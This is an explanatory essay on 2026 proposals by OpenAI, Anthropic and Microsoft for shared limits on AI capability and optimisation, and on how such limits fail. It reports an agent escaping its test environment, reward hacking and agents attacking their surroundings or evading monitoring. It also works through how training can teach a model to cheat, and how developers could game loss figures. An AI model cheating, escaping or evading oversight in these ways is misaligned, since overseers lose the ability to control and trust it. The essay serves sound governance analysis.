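This reply is weak for mathematics, because a proof checker leaves little to dispute and the remaining danger comes from what the agents can access. It is much stronger for an agent that runs a business or advises a government, where no checker exists and a mistake may not show up for years. The two sides could agree about both cases and still disagree about whether, by default, developers should have to justify a strong search before running it, or someone else should have to show that the proxy is unsafe before developers stop.

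## Proposals for a shared ceiling: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in 2026

A developer that sets its own limit on optimisation will be tempted to loosen it. Each small increase brings a gain that the developer can see at once, such as more solved problems, while nobody knows where the breaking point is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 increases. The first increase then has a 1% chance of passing it. After 50 safe increases the record looks perfect, but the chance for the next one has risen to 2%, because only 50 places are left. (A safe record can also be reassuring. If every increase carries the same unknown risk, 50 without trouble suggest that the risk is small. The record alone doesn't tell the developer which case applies.)

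Competition adds to the temptation to loosen a limit. Suppose a company that loosens its limit wins 3 units of business from its only rival, but adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 units. The table gives the company's expected result.

| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival loosens its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limit | 0 | −4 |
| Company loosens its limit | 2 | −2 |

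Each company gains by loosening its limit on optimisation, whatever its rival does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement would help both, provided each can check that the other is complying. It would not necessarily protect anyone else, because the companies might agree to accept a risk that falls mostly on the public.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), written by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The paper also proposes that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

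Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. They say OpenAI's own pause in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the present text, which does not set a specific limit that a company could break.

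The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore expects better prediction to bring new abilities, including some that nobody is testing for.

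Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

A lower loss is better. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of about 0.9, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69. OpenAI measures the loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so people also call it pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

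Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and current auditing methods to work less well at that level. He proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

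OpenAI also published scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate but less than eight months at the later one, so developers might have little time to agree on a limit before they reached it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small.

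### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons against basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to combine the results of many tests into a single scale. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarises his post.

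| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar losses. A ceiling just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

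Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure, for example by changing how they train a model or format the test. One crude method would be to multiply every probability the model reports by 0.8 and spread the remaining 20% evenly over all tokens. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, and the developer could undo the change before deploying the model. But the model's log-perplexity would rise by up to ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, enough to move it from 0.68 to 0.90. An inspector with access to the model would catch this method, but might miss a subtler change to the training data.

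Comparing companies' losses can mislead even if everyone reports them honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy. The companies would still need to use the same test text. Kaplan's curve and OpenAI's come from different private code, so only their shapes are comparable.

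The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Instead of relying on a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Any of these measures would need such auditors, because the most capable models may never reach the public. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September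 and November, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes the November model as a clear advance on the company's best public model.

### Ceilings on capability and ceilings on optimisation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing limits on capability, or what a model can do, which is different from optimisation pressure. A very capable model that answers a question once may be under little pressure, while a weak model is under a lot if its developer draws 10,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

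A ceiling on capability can still reduce the harm from optimisation, because a weaker model finds fewer ways to cheat. But it can also increase the pressure to optimise if it covers only one source of capability. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o despite a much lower loss. A company that had reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which optimises them directly against imperfect rewards. The ceiling would then slow capability growth but make reward hacking more likely.

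In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their capability scores to the underlying model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

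Ivanov points out that halving the pace might still be worthwhile. But the companies in his data were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a cap, they would probably move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, and scores at a fixed loss might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

Governments have had a similar problem with rules based on the scale of pretraining. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were already turning to methods these rules were not designed for, such as having models reason for longer when in use.

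### What developers can measure now

MIRI's 2016 agenda offered no general way to measure optimisation. Developers now have several partial measures, and a company can get around a ceiling that limits only one of them.

| Measure | What it tracks | Where the pressure can go instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates, n | Selection among finished outputs | Training, or revising outputs after scoring them |
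| KL divergence | Distance a model has moved from its starting point | Larger searches in use, or a new starting point |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of text | Reinforcement learning and longer runs |
| Capability index | Test results after training | More agents, longer runs, or deliberately poor test results |
| Agent-hours | Amount of work in use | Stronger models that do more in each hour |

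None of these gives a common unit for comparing models. Suppose one model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and another on 50%. Training each to solve it every time moves the first at least 4.6 nats from its starting point and the second at least 0.69. A shared cap of 1 nat would block the first model's training and could allow the second's, even though the training would make both equally able to solve the problem. Hours of work aren't comparable between agents either if one is much more capable than the other.

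Computing power comes closest to a common measure, since training and searching both use it, but it is a poor guide to the capability a company gets from it. According to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations per training run would not have stopped those models.

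Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three other figures that a company could publish: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. If the last figure separated reinforcement learning from pretraining, outsiders could see whether a cap on one was shifting effort to the other.

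### Arguments from outside the companies

Some outside researchers think the proposals do not go far enough. Davidmanheim considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives, but argues that limiting pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient. He would first stop all training until developers agree on rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how large it is. A pause would avoid setting a numerical limit without knowing the risk, but it would delay every benefit of better models. A company that stopped alone would face the same competitive loss as one that kept a strict limit.

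Replying to him, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on the capability of individual models. He argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, so capability could jump as soon as somebody lifted or broke it. He would rather limit computing power or, as a second choice, require a delay before deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a related delay, in which companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This targets the feedback from one model to the next, but it does not limit how hard a model optimises after the wait.

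Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone can get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is safe. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's second principle, because if nobody can show that the safeguards are adequate, either the first limit becomes permanent or the companies accept weaker evidence. They would be judging that weaker evidence under the same commercial pressure that made a shared limit necessary.

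Ajeya Cotra of METR is more favourable, calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around in many possible schemes. Her view and Kaplan's are compatible if loss serves as an early warning, with a sharp fall prompting closer testing. A company would then gain less by faking its loss figure, because no permission would depend on a good score alone.

### Microsoft's rule for the model itself

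Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, covers how a model behaves, not how capable it is. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

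This addresses a problem that a ceiling on capability leaves open. An agent that reliably gave up on impossible tasks would have no reason to attack its surroundings, however capable it was. OpenAI also found that better instructions could cut such attacks more than a hundredfold, which suggests that a model's learned response to rules can greatly affect how often it attacks.

But the model has to learn the habit from imperfect training. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected cheat loses 1 and an honest failure earns 0. If the overseer detects 20% of cheats, cheating on an impossible task earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and training teaches the model to break the rule. The developer could reward honest failure with more than 0.6, but a model with a 50% chance of succeeding honestly would then earn more by giving up. Once the overseer detects more than half of all cheats, honest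 failure earns more than cheating without any extra reward. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the oversight during training, which is why Maier and colleagues asked for a separate limit.

Microsoft had not used the draft code in training, so nobody yet knows how well it would work. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Developers can also back up the learned habit with software outside the model that ends a run after a fixed number of failed attempts.
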